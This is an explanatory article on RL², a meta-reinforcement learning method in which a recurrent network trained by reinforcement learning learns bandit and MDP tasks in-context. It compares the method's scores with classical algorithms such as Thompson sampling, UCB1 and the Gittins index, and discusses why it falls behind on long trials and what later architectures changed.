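# RL²: how close recurrent networks trained by reinforcement learning come to classical bandit algorithms

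## How can a reinforcement learner be trained to contain a second one?

RL² uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network that can itself learn new tasks from reward. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a network so that its actions earn more reward from an environment. The process is slow. In 2016 the best systems for Atari games needed tens of thousands of episodes of play per game, while a human tester needed about two hours. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) attributed most of this difference to the prior knowledge that people bring to a new game and the networks lacked. They therefore trained one network on many related tasks, so that its weights would come to hold the knowledge common to those tasks.

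The network has to be recurrent, meaning it carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each time step to the next. Earlier events can then affect later actions even though the weights stay fixed. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the outer learner, changes the weights slowly over many tasks. The inner learner exists only as activity in the trained network and adapts to one new task within a few steps or episodes. Researchers call this kind of training meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL.

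To judge the inner learner, Duan and colleagues needed tasks that already had good learning algorithms. They took most of these tasks from bandit theory.

### Bandits and the classical rules

A multi-armed bandit is about the simplest task in which a learner has to explore. The player chooses among k options, called arms, each of which pays out with an unknown probability. The player has a fixed number of pulls and wants the largest total payoff. Each pull can go to the arm with the best record, for its immediate payoff, or to a neglected arm, for information that is useful only if enough pulls remain to act on it.

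In the RL² experiments, each arm gave a reward of 1 or 0, with the probability of a 1 drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The experiments used 5, 10 or 50 arms and 10, 100 or 500 pulls. The uniform prior makes the player's beliefs easy to update. The belief about each arm is a Beta distribution with two parameters, both starting at 1. Each success adds one to the first parameter, and each failure adds one to the second (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017, *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*). The mean of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b).

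Suppose there are two arms, A and B. The player has pulled A five times, with three successes and two failures, and has never pulled B. The belief about A is Beta(4, 3), with mean 4/7, or about 0.571. The belief about B is still Beta(1, 1), with mean 0.5. The player must now choose which arm to pull next.

The greedy rule picks the arm with the higher mean, so it pulls A. It can keep pulling A for a long time, because B's estimate changes only when the learner pulls B. A common fix, ε-greedy, picks a random arm with a small probability ε and otherwise acts greedily.

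UCB1 adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's estimated mean and pulls the arm with the highest sum:

UCBᵢ(t) = μ̂ᵢ(t − 1) + c √( 2 log t / Tᵢ(t − 1) )

Here μ̂ᵢ is the estimated mean of arm i, Tᵢ is the number of times the player has pulled it, and c sets the size of the bonus. Duan and colleagues started every arm with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives A a count of 7 and B a count of 2. On the sixth pull with c = 0.2, A scores 0.715 and B scores 0.768, so UCB1 tries B. With c = 0.1, the scores are 0.643 and 0.634, so UCB1 stays with A. In the doctoral thesis *Meta Learning for Control*, which retells the RL² work, Duan (2017) reports that 0.1 worked best on trials of 10 pulls and 0.2, which makes the player explore more, on trials of 100 and 500.

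Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws one random value from each arm's Beta distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. It therefore chooses each arm with the probability that the arm is the best, given the evidence so far. In the example, it pulls B with probability 3/7, or about 43%. Its advantage over ε-greedy appears once some arms are known to be bad. Russo and colleagues describe a case with two well-tested arms, whose means are close to 0.6 and 0.4, and a third arm that has hardly been tried. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, whereas ε-greedy's random pulls choose the second arm as often as the third. Duan and colleagues also ran an optimistic variant, which draws several samples and uses the most favourable.

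The Gittins index takes more explaining. It belongs to a version of the problem that never ends, in which a payoff t steps ahead counts for βᵗ of its face value, with β below 1. The index of an arm is

G = max over τ ≥ 1 of E[ Σ βᵗ rₜ ] / E[ Σ βᵗ ]

where both sums run from t = 0 to τ − 1, rₜ is the payoff at step t, and τ is a rule for when to stop pulling the arm, which may depend on the results so far. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, reads the index as a fair charge: the most a gambler would pay per pull for access to the arm, with the right to walk away at any time. His table for β = 0.9 gives 0.658 for Beta(4, 3) and 0.703 for Beta(1, 1), so the Gittins rule pulls the untried arm B. The charge for B can exceed its mean of 0.5 because the gambler drops the arm if it disappoints and keeps it if it turns out well. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins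 Index*, put the same idea more generally, as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. The rule is also a relative of UCB1. When the player is patient enough, the index acts as a Bayesian upper confidence bound, according to *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019).

Always pulling the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal for the discounted, endless problem, meaning no other policy has a higher expected discounted reward, given the prior. The theorem surprised people because of the work it saves. With k arms that can each be in m states, a direct solution must handle mᵏ combinations. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, explain how the index replaces that with k separate one-arm problems. This works because an arm does not change unless the player pulls it.

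However, a trial of 10 or 500 pulls ends, and its payoffs all count equally. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, points out that the optimality theorem then fails, and that an index policy is optimal in full generality only under geometric discounting. The two-arm example is small enough to solve exactly by working backwards from the last pull. The table gives the expected total payoff for starting with A or B and playing perfectly afterwards.

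| Pulls left | Begin with A | Begin with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.143 | 1.119 |
| 3 | 1.750 | 1.750 |
| 4 | 2.357 | 2.381 |

With one or two pulls left, B is not worth trying. With three, the choice makes no difference, and with four, B is better. The discounted index cannot reproduce this because it ranks B above A however close the end is. A finite-horizon index can instead depend on the number of rounds left. Lattimore shows that this index falls towards the plain average as the end approaches, while UCB's bonus for a neglected arm keeps growing. He found the finite-horizon index to be a very good heuristic, though not exactly optimal. The Gittins index was therefore a strong baseline in the RL² experiments, but not an upper bound on performance.

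### Markov decision processes

In most tasks, unlike in a bandit problem, an action can change the situation the player faces next. Such tasks are usually described as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor and a time limit. A tabular MDP has few enough states and actions that the transition probabilities fit in a table. Duan and colleagues generated random tabular MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions. They drew the transition probabilities from a flat Dirichlet distribution (the many-outcome counterpart of a uniform Beta) and the average rewards from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. Each episode lasted 10 steps and began in the same state.

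A learner that meets such an MDP for the first time has to find out where its actions lead as well as what they pay. The classical methods in the comparison carry over ideas from bandits:

- PSRL extends Thompson sampling: at the start of each episode it draws one complete MDP from the posterior and follows that MDP's best policy until the episode ends.
- OPSRL is its optimistic variant, which draws several samples.
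- UCRL2 plans as if the most favourable MDP consistent with its current knowledge were the true one.
- BEB adds a reward bonus for states and actions that it has rarely visited.

People designed each of these rules by hand and then proved or measured how well it explored. RL² leaves the rule itself to training.

### How RL² trains the network

The method needs a task distribution ρ that the experimenter can sample from. Duan and colleagues use the word "trial" for the full series of n episodes on one sampled task. In a bandit, each episode is a single pull.

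1. The training program draws a task M from ρ and gives the network a fresh hidden state.
2. At every step the network receives the current state of the task, its own last action, the reward that followed, and a termination flag, which is 1 if an episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. Placeholder values fill the gaps on the first step.
3. The network updates its hidden state and outputs a probability for each action. The program samples an action, and the environment responds.
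4. At the end of an episode the environment goes back to a starting state, but the network keeps its hidden state. Only when all n episodes are over does the program wipe the hidden state and draw another task.
5. After collecting a batch of experience, the outer learner changes the weights to raise the expected reward per trial.

An ordinary network policy receives only the state of its environment, and in a bandit the state never changes. Without its last action and reward as inputs, the network could not tell a good arm from a bad one. Keeping the hidden state across episodes matters just as much in longer tasks. In the paper's third test, the agent visited the same maze twice to find a hidden target. The best plan is to search efficiently on the first visit, remember where the target is and walk straight to it on the second. Duan and colleagues also tried architectures that reset part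 of the hidden state after each episode, but saw no improvement.

Written out, the outer learner maximizes

J(θ) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ],  with M drawn from ρ

where θ stands for the network's weights, γ is the discount factor, and the sum runs over every step of the trial, straight through the boundaries between episodes. The expectation covers the draw of the task, the chance events within it and the network's own random choices.

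The network has an incentive to explore because the formula sums payoffs over many pulls. The formula has no separate term for exploration, and Duan and colleagues added no bonus for it. In the two-arm example, pulling B lowers the expected payoff of the next pull by 0.071, so an objective that covered only that pull would train the network towards A. With four pulls left, pulling B slightly raises the expected total, because a lucky result changes the later pulls, whose payoffs also count. The outer learner strengthens any behaviour that raises the total, including pulls that are useful only for the information they provide. The same objective also trains the network to stop exploring in time. Duan and colleagues note that maximizing J amounts to minimizing cumulative pseudo-regret, the expected shortfall against a player who knew the task from the start. This follows because the informed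 player's score does not depend on θ.

The network was small and generic. It had a layer of 256 gated recurrent units (GRUs), a standard design that makes recurrent networks easier to train over many time steps, followed by a layer that turned the hidden state into action probabilities. The outer learner was Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which estimates from sampled trials how to change the weights and limits how far each update may shift the policy. To reduce the noise in these estimates, the experimenters trained a second recurrent network, the baseline, to predict future reward, so that TRPO could credit an action with the difference between the actual return and the prediction. The discount was 0.99 per step, which gives late rewards in a long trial little weight. Training ran for up to 1,000 updates on bandits and up to 10,000 on tabular MDPs. Duan's thesis names Proximal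 Policy Optimization when describing the method, but its settings tables list TRPO for these experiments, as the paper does.

### The hidden task

To the outer learner, all the tasks together form one large environment. This environment is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), because its full state consists of the task M and the current state within M, and the network observes only the latter. The best possible solution is the Bayes-optimal policy. An agent following it keeps a probability distribution over the tasks it might be in, updates that distribution by Bayes' rule after every step, and chooses each action for its combined effect on immediate reward and later knowledge. By definition, no network can score higher on J, except by luck in a finite test.

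For the bandits, that distribution is described by the Beta parameters, two numbers per arm. A network that plays perfectly would need to carry the same information in its hidden state in some form, along with the number of pulls left. The network is not explicitly trained to count successes and failures, so if it learns to, it is because counting increases its reward.

The trained network's strategy is optimal only relative to ρ. If it trained on arms whose payoff probabilities were drawn uniformly, it has at best learned the optimal strategy for such arms. Suppose it now faces two arms, one that always pays and one that pays half the time. A single failure on one arm proves that the other is better. But after five successes and then a failure on its first arm, a player using the optimal strategy for uniform arms would still estimate that arm's payoff probability at 0.75 and the untried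 arm's at 0.5, and with only a pull or two left it would stay with the first arm.

Computing the ideal policy exactly is possible only for short trials. With five arms, the number of possible records of successes and failures grows from about 185,000 for 10 pulls to about 47 trillion for 100. Duan's thesis adds exact dynamic programming, the same backward calculation as in the two-arm table, to the bandit comparison. The solver gave answers for 10 pulls, but for 100 and 500 it ran out of memory after more than eight hours. On long trials, the experimenters could therefore compare RL² with good heuristics but not with the optimum.

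Duan and colleagues trace the reduction to A. A. Feldbaum's 1960 dual control theory, in which a controller has to both steer a system and improve its own estimate of that system. Feldbaum already saw that dynamic programming solves the problem in principle but is usually impractical. For the idea of a recurrent network that learns through its activity, they cite 2001 work by Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell. Those networks learned small synthetic problems on the fly from a sequence of examples with correct answers. The examples arrived regardless of what the network did, whereas an RL² network has to explore because it gathers evidence through its own actions. J. X. Wang and colleagues independently arrived at much the same set-up in 2016. Duan describes the two studies as complementary, with Wang's group drawing the connections to neuroscience and his own looking more closely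 at the method's strengths and limits.

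## How close did the networks come to the classical algorithms?

### Bandits

Duan and colleagues compared RL² with the classical rules in nine bandit settings, one for each combination of arm count and trial length. In each setting they averaged the total payoff over 1,000 random bandits. They tuned every parameter of the classical rules, such as the c in UCB1, separately for each setting, and kept the highest-scoring of several approximations to the Gittins index. They also gave the Gittins index and Thompson sampling the true prior, whereas RL² had to learn it from training, which could take as many as 250 million practice pulls.

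The table gives the average total payoff in seven of the nine settings.

| Pulls (n) | Arms (k) | Random | Greedy | Thompson | Optimistic Thompson | UCB1 | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 49.9 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 77.9 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 67.7 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
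| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 406.7 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 10 | 249.0 | 395.0 | 429.5 | 438.9 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 437.6 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² had the highest or joint highest average in all three 10-pull settings and in two of the three 100-pull settings. Duan and colleagues did not find this very surprising, because the published algorithms mostly aim to keep regret low in the long run, which leaves a little room to beat them on a trial of known length. The 10-pull settings are also a weak test of exploration. With five arms, the greedy rule, which never explores on purpose, matched the Gittins index at 6.6.

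At 500 pulls, RL² earned less than the Gittins index whatever the number of arms. On a scale where random play is 0% and the Gittins index is 100%, RL² reached about 97% with 5 or 10 arms and 88% with 50. The gap looks larger when measured by regret, the reward lost by not knowing the best arm from the start. A player who knew the best of k arms would earn k/(k + 1) per pull on average, or about 490 over 500 pulls with 50 arms. The Gittins index earned about 26 less than that and RL² about 51 less, so RL²'s regret was roughly twice as large.

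The five-arm result is less certain. The reward rate of the best of five arms varies so much between bandits that an average over 1,000 bandits has a standard error of about 2.2 points at 500 pulls. If the methods faced different sets of bandits, luck could explain RL²'s shortfall of 4.2 points. Luck could not explain the 24.8-point shortfall with 50 arms, where the best arm's reward rate is nearly always close to 100%. The network could have done better with 50 arms, since the same architecture matched the Gittins index when the experimenters trained it to imitate that rule.

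RL² still beat plain Thompson sampling in this hardest setting, by 438.9 to 427.2, and narrowly beat the optimistic variant. But Thompson sampling is a weak baseline when there are many arms. If the player has found an arm that gives a reward 90% of the time and 40 others remain untried, there is about a 98% chance that at least one of the 40 random draws for those arms exceeds 0.9. The rule therefore nearly always leaves the good arm to try a new one. That can make sense when thousands of pulls remain, but it is wasteful in a short trial. With 50 arms and 100 pulls, Thompson sampling scored 64.5, well below the greedy rule's 78.0. UCB1 is a better comparison for the 500-pull setting, and it beat RL² by almost 19 points.

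### Random MDPs

The pattern was similar on the random tabular MDPs. The next table sets RL² against whichever classical method did best at each trial length.

| Episodes (n) | RL² | Best classical method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 156.2 | 150.2 (BEB) | +4.0% |
| 25 | 445.7 | 427.8 (BEB) | +4.2% |
| 50 | 936.1 | 930.7 (OPSRL) | +0.6% |
| 75 | 1428.8 | 1449.2 (OPSRL) | −1.4% |
| 100 | 1913.7 | 1973.9 (OPSRL) | −3.0% |

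RL² led at 10, 25 and 50 episodes. At 75 it came second to OPSRL, narrowly ahead of UCRL2. At 100 episodes, PSRL, UCRL2 and BEB had also overtaken it, though it remained far above ε-greedy's total reward of 1778.2. Between the 75-episode and 100-episode settings, OPSRL's average reward per episode rose from 19.3 to 19.7, while RL²'s rose only from 19.05 to 19.14.

Duan and colleagues think RL² won the short trials because it started exploiting sooner. In ten episodes of 10 steps, the learner visits each of the 50 state-action pairs twice on average. Fully describing the task takes 450 transition probabilities and 50 average rewards, so two visits per pair leave most of it unknown. A method that tries to learn the whole MDP before exploiting will run out of time, whereas RL² trained on trials of exactly this length.

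Early exploitation cannot fully explain RL²'s advantage, because the greedy method also exploits from the start and scored only 134.8 at ten episodes. RL² probably also benefits from being able to change its behaviour at every step. The greedy method updated its beliefs only once per episode, and PSRL keeps one policy for a whole episode. In a trial of only ten episodes, that delay hurts performance. The experiments did not separate the effect of adapting at every step from that of early exploitation.

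### Mazes

The third test, the maze search, did not compare RL² with a classical algorithm. It tested whether RL² could work from images. The agent saw a first-person view of a 5 × 5 maze and had two episodes in it, each up to 250 steps long. On 1,000 new combinations of maze and target, it reached the target more than 99% of the time. Its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so it was using what it had seen in the first. In 9 × 9 mazes, a size it had not trained on, the average fell from 180.1 steps to 151.8. Extra episodes brought no further improvement in either size.

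The agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again in the second episode. Its second route was longer than its first in 8% of the small mazes and 29% of the large ones. Performance also varied greatly with the random starting weights, and the figures above come from the best training run.

### Independent results

The best independent support for the bandit result appeared within days of the original paper. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a smaller, 48-unit recurrent network using a different outer learner, advantage actor-critic. Their first task had two independent arms, with payoff probabilities drawn from a uniform distribution, and each trial lasted 100 pulls. They trained networks with 100 random combinations of learning rate and discount factor, each for 20,000 trials, and tested them on 300 new bandits.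 They used the first 150 to select the five best networks and the other 150 to measure those five networks' performance.

Those five networks had lower average regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, but higher regret than the Gittins index. Wang and colleagues plotted the regret without listing the values, so only the ranking can be compared with the earlier table. The networks ranked slightly lower than RL² did in the 100-pull settings of Duan and colleagues, where RL² slightly outperformed Gittins with 5 and 10 arms. This may be because they had less training, with 2 million pulls (20,000 trials of 100) compared with up to 250 million in the RL² experiments.

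The classical rules were designed for independent arms. Wang and colleagues also tried bandits with a hidden structure that a network could learn to use. In one version, the two arms' payoff probabilities always summed to 1, so each pull gave information about both. Networks trained on these linked arms beat networks trained on independent arms when tested on linked arms, but did worse when tested on independent ones. This confirms that the inner learner depends on the training distribution.

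A task with eleven arms shows how large the trained network's advantage over Thompson sampling can be. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identifies the arm that pays 5. Over a trial of five pulls, pulling the eleventh arm first and then the best arm four times earns 20.55 on average. Trying the first ten arms in turn until one pays 5, then staying with it, earns 11 on average. The network learned to pull the informative arm first. Thompson sampling, even with the true prior, searched among the other ten because the informative arm never pays the most.

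Reruns of the original RL² settings have mostly covered short trials. One open-source PyTorch reimplementation, which used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) as the outer learner, closely matched the paper in the settings where its recurrent network ran. It scored 6.7 and 78.7 on five-arm bandits with 10 and 100 pulls, the same as the original, and 157.3 on ten-episode MDPs, compared with the original's 156.2. The rerun's scores are peaks during training, which favours it slightly. Its results table has no entries for the recurrent network on any 500-pull bandit or on MDPs with more than ten episodes. The documentation for *ReLearn*, a reinforcement learning library that keeps the original's TRPO, covers only the five-arm, 10-pull bandit. It gives an expected score of about 6.6 or 6.7 after 50 rounds of training.

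Beating Thompson sampling on a small bandit is weak evidence that a network has learned the value of information. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), a meta-RL agent earned more than Thompson sampling and ε-greedy on a three-armed bandit. When the discount factor that lets later episodes count towards earlier choices was set to zero, the agent no longer had a direct incentive to gather information for later, but it still explored and lost little reward.

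### Scores above the Gittins index

Some published scores seem to put other meta-learning methods well ahead of both RL² and the Gittins index. Deleu, Guiroy and Hosseini tested MAML and Reptile on the same bandits in *On the reproducibility of gradient-based Meta-Reinforcement Learning baselines*. These methods train starting weights from which one or a few gradient steps adapt the network to a new task, rather than learning the task in the network's activations. Over 500 pulls, MAML scored 416.8 with five arms and 448.0 with ten, compared with 405.8 and 437.8 for the Gittins index.

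These scores almost certainly leave out the rewards collected during learning. Deleu and colleagues do not state which pulls they counted, so this is an inference from their algorithm and numbers. MAML first collects n pulls with its starting policy and only then updates the weights. The policy has no memory, so it cannot react to payoffs while it collects them, and it averages 0.5 per pull, or 250 over 500 pulls. The score of 416.8 is instead close to the expected total from pulling the best of five arms every time, which is 500 × 5/6, or 416.7. The counted rewards must therefore come from new pulls made after the update.

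Deleu and colleagues quote much lower earlier MAML scores of 67.1 and 70.1 for 100 pulls with 5 and 10 arms, and report improving on them. A method that used 50 pulls to collect data at random and then pulled the best arm 50 times would earn 66.7 and 70.5. The two sets of MAML scores may therefore differ mainly in which rewards they include, although the match could be a coincidence.

The RL² scores count every pull, while the new MAML and Reptile scores leave out an initial round of practice, so they are not comparable. Even with that practice, MAML scored 446.8 and Reptile 454.0 on 500 pulls with 50 arms, both below the Gittins index at 463.7.

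### The long trials

No one appears to have independently rerun the 500-pull bandits, or the 75- and 100-episode MDPs, with the original kind of recurrent network, so the original figures for the settings where RL² did worst come from only one group's experiments.

Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2023) ran the closest thing to a rerun in *RL^3*, where they needed an RL² baseline for their own method. They replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, which has direct access to the whole history of a trial, and TRPO with PPO. They also gave the network the number of steps so far. For each setting, they trained three networks and reported the median network's score on 1,000 new tasks. With five arms, it scored 76.9 on 100 pulls and 392.1 on 500, with standard errors of 0.6 and 2.5. Both scores are somewhat below the original RL² results of 78.7 and 401.6.

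Bhatia and colleagues' results on random MDPs bear more directly on the weakness at long horizons. They measured reward as a fraction of what a policy computed with full knowledge of the MDP would earn. A good learner should approach 1 as the trial gets longer, because the reward lost to early exploration is spread over more steps. Up to 500 steps, or 50 episodes, their RL² network did about as well as their new method. On longer trials its fraction fell while the new method's kept rising. The original RL² network had lost its lead over OPSRL between 50 and 75 episodes, so the weakness appeared at a similar length even though the two studies used different networks and outer learners.

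## Why did they fall behind on long trials, and has the gap been closed?

### The imitation test

Duan and colleagues ran one experiment to find out why RL² fell short on the hardest bandit, which had 50 arms and 500 pulls. They used the Gittins index to play bandits, recorded the choices, and trained a network with the same architecture as RL² to predict them. In this supervised learning, the network gets the correct answer for every pull, whereas a reinforcement learner gets only the rewards from the arms it chose. On new bandits, this network earned as much reward as the Gittins index.

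The network can therefore represent a good enough policy. A hidden state of 256 numbers can hold what a player needs to know about 50 arms over 500 pulls, and gradient descent can find suitable weights when the training data contain the right answers. Reinforcement learning may still fail to find them. The imitator's data already contained well-judged exploration, whereas RL² has to discover by chance that a run of poor pulls can lead to a better arm, and then connect a small gain much later with those pulls. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) make the same distinction in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* for the whole field, which is now often called in-context reinforcement learning. They find it unsurprising that a network trained to copy a learning algorithm behaves like one, but surprising that a network trained only on reward does too.

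Duan and colleagues concluded that the outer learner was the immediate bottleneck, and said that extremely long trials might also need a better architecture. They reported no imitation test for the random MDPs, which demand more memory. A 50-arm bandit requires 100 counts, two per arm. An MDP with 10 states and 5 actions requires counts for 500 possible transitions and 50 reward averages, about twice as many numbers as the network had units. The evidence that the outer learner was the bottleneck is therefore much stronger for bandits than for MDPs.

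### What the training settings imply

Duan and colleagues did not work out which part of the reinforcement learning caused the gap. Their published settings suggest some candidates, but they did not report the arithmetic below on discounting and batch size, which is inferred from those settings.

One possible cause is the discount of 0.99 per step. In a 500-pull trial, the first 100 pulls carry about 64% of the total weight in the training objective and the last 100 about 1%, while the published scores count every pull equally. TRPO implementations usually reduce this imbalance by giving late actions as much influence on the update as early ones. But they still discount the rewards that follow each action, so training evaluates each decision mainly by the next 100 or so pulls.

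The discount is enough to discourage worthwhile exploration. Suppose that 100 pulls into the trial, the player has an arm that gives a reward 90% of the time, and many arms remain untried. About one untried arm in 20 gives a reward more than 95% of the time, and such arms average 97.5%. If finding one takes 20 pulls, the player loses about 8 rewards during the search, because an untried arm gives a reward only 50% of the time on average. The better arm then brings in an extra 0.075 rewards per pull for the remaining 380 pulls, or about 28 rewards. With the discount, the loss is about 7.3 and the gain only 6.0, before counting any pulls needed to confirm the discovery. A network trained perfectly on the discounted objective would therefore stay with its 90% arm.

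The same calculation fits the MDP results. Each episode has 10 steps, so in a 100-episode trial the first 10 episodes carry 63% of the weight and those after the 50th together carry less than 1%. RL² led in trials of 50 episodes but not in trials of 75.

Batch size may also help explain the gap. Each update used 250,000 steps of experience, which is 25,000 trials of 10 pulls but 500 trials of 500 pulls. On the MDPs, the number of trials per update fell from 2,500 with 10 episodes per trial to 250 with 100. Because all the decisions in a trial concern the same task, a batch of long trials contains less independent evidence about whether a way of exploring works in general.

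It is also harder to work out which pull deserves the credit for a later payoff. Kveton, Mladenov and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning Bandit Policies by Gradient Ascent*, give the gradient that a bandit policy follows in training:

∇r = Σₜ E[ ∇ log π(Iₜ | Hₜ) · Σₛ Yₛ ],  with s running from t to n

Here π(Iₜ | Hₜ) is the probability of the arm chosen at pull t given the history so far, and Yₛ is the payoff at pull s. The formula multiplies the term for each choice by every payoff from that pull onwards, although most of those payoffs have little to do with that choice. A 10-pull trial has 55 such products and a 500-pull trial has 125,250, so a simple estimate of the gradient becomes very noisy.

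Kveton and colleagues also had difficulty training recurrent networks on trials of 200 pulls or more, even after subtracting baselines to reduce noise, so they trained each network on 20-pull trials first and then on 200-pull trials. On two-armed bandits with payoff probabilities drawn from a uniform distribution, the networks then beat Thompson sampling but earned less than the Gittins index. Their objective had no discount, so discounting cannot be the only obstacle to training on long trials.

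Duan and colleagues reduced the noise by relying on their baseline network's predictions, which made credit for delayed benefits depend on those predictions. The training program credited each action with the surprises that followed it. A surprise was the amount by which the new payoff plus the new prediction exceeded the previous prediction. In the bandit and MDP experiments, the weight on these surprises shrank by a factor of 0.297 per step, so a surprise five steps later counted for about 0.2%. The policy could therefore learn the value of an exploratory pull that paid off 100 pulls later only after the baseline network had learned to predict the benefit soon after the pull. The imitation test needed no such predictions, which may be part of the reason it succeeded.

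### Replacing the recurrent network

Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues (2017) tested a different architecture, SNAIL, in *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner*. They suspected that recurrent networks struggle because the hidden state has to retain information about an early pull through every later update. SNAIL gives later steps more direct access to earlier ones through temporal convolutions and attention. Each convolutional layer combines every step with one a fixed distance back. This distance doubles from layer to layer, so nine layers can span a 500-pull trial. Attention looks up particular past steps by their content.

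For the bandits and MDPs, Mishra and colleagues kept TRPO and the original settings, including the discount and batch size, so the comparison changes the architecture but leaves the other suspected causes unchanged. They ran SNAIL themselves but copied the RL² and classical scores from Duan and colleagues. The MDP scores in the table are fractions of what a planner with full knowledge of the MDP would earn. OPSRL is the best classical method at these lengths.

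| Task | RL² | SNAIL | Gittins (bandits) or OPSRL (MDPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 pulls, 5 arms | 401.6 | 408.1 ± 4.9 | 405.8 |
| 500 pulls, 10 arms | 432.5 | 432.4 ± 3.5 | 437.8 |
| 500 pulls, 50 arms | 438.9 | 442.6 ± 2.5 | 463.7 |
| 1,000 pulls, 50 arms | 847.4 | 889.8 ± 5.6 | 944.1 |
| MDP, 50 episodes | 0.902 | 0.908 ± 0.003 | 0.897 |
| MDP, 75 episodes | 0.918 | 0.930 ± 0.002 | 0.931 |
| MDP, 100 episodes | 0.922 | 0.941 ± 0.003 | 0.951 |

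On the 50-arm, 500-pull bandit, SNAIL closed only about 15% of the gap between RL² and the Gittins index. A small gain is what one would expect from the imitation test, which showed that RL²'s architecture was already good enough for that task. SNAIL helped far more on the MDPs, where it matched OPSRL at 75 episodes and closed about two thirds of the gap at 100.

The 1,000-pull result is harder to interpret because it is unclear how the RL² network was trained. Mishra and colleagues credit its score to Duan and colleagues, but the RL² paper has no 1,000-pull setting. If the score is right, RL² earned 0.878 per pull in 500-pull trials and only 0.847 in 1,000-pull trials, whereas a good learner's average should rise with trial length. A short planning horizon alone would not produce this drop, because a network that stopped exploring too soon could still keep pulling the best arm it had found.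 The drop suggests that training got worse as trials grew longer. SNAIL's average rose slightly, from 0.885 to 0.890, and SNAIL closed 44% of the gap at 1,000 pulls, which supports Duan and colleagues' guess that very long trials would need a better architecture.

Removing parts of SNAIL confirmed that bandits and MDPs require different abilities. Without attention, the network did just as well on bandits, but its score on 100-episode MDPs fell from 0.941 to 0.728. Mishra and colleagues point out that a bandit player only has to update running totals. With attention alone, the network did no better than random on either task. This was probably specific to their set-up, because Bhatia and colleagues later trained plain transformers successfully on both.

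### Adding a conventional learner

In RL³, Bhatia and colleagues run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm alongside the network during each trial. The algorithm estimates the task's transition probabilities and average rewards from the steps seen so far, then plans as if those estimates were correct. This produces a Q-value for each action, which estimates the reward from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. In addition to the usual history, the network receives the Q-values for its current state and the number of times it has tried each action there.

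These extra inputs stay the same size however long the trial lasts, and they become more accurate as data accumulate. Early in a trial, when the estimates are poor, the network can rely on what it learned in training about exploring such tasks. Late in a trial, it can ignore most of the history and choose the action with the highest Q-value.

RL³'s advantage over RL² depended on the length of the adaptation period, the number of steps the agent spends on one task. On five-armed bandits, RL³ scored 77.5 over 100 pulls and 393.2 over 500, both within the margin of error of the transformer version of RL². On random MDPs, RL³ pulled ahead only beyond 500 steps, where RL²'s performance declined. In grid mazes, RL³ was already clearly ahead with periods of 250 and 350 steps, and it matched RL²'s final performance with 50% and 30% of the training iterations, respectively.

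RL³ therefore avoided the decline on long MDP trials, though partly because a conventional algorithm did the long-run learning. Bhatia and colleagues did not run OPSRL or the other classical methods, so their results do not show whether RL³ would regain the lead that RL² lost. The results also do not separate the possible causes of the decline, because the Q-values both reduce the burden on memory and make future reward easier to predict, which helps the outer learner assign credit.

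Bhatia and colleagues also trained a small network that had no memory and received only each arm's average payoff and pull count, which carry the same information as the arm's Beta parameters. Over 500 pulls it scored 391.8, almost the same as the transformer with the full history. The Gittins index scored 405.8 in the original experiments. The two studies used different random bandits, but the 14-point difference is about four times its standard error. Even when the network did not have to remember past pulls, reinforcement learning did not find a policy as good as the Gittins index. This test used only five arms, and PPO in place of TRPO.

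### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have made progress on long trials, but mostly on tasks other than bandits. Standard transformers can look up any earlier step, but the computation required grows with the square of the history's length. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of that computation by using two kinds of memory. Within an episode, the memory is a small model whose parameters change by a gradient step with each new observation. Those parameters act as the hidden state, while the weights set by the outer learner stay fixed. At the end of the episode, the agent stores a short summary, and in later episodes it uses attention to search the summaries instead of every past step.

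The clearest gains came in mazes where the agent earned a reward only for reaching the goal. METTA visited 45% of the accessible maze on average, compared with 25% and 33% for two transformer methods, and needed 195 steps per attempt, compared with their 427 and 373. Performance fell sharply when Najar and colleagues switched off the updates to the within-episode memory. The same change made little difference on a set of robot tasks where the agent could see its goal. Better memory seems to matter most when the agent has to collect sparse evidence over a long period, as it did for SNAIL on the MDPs.

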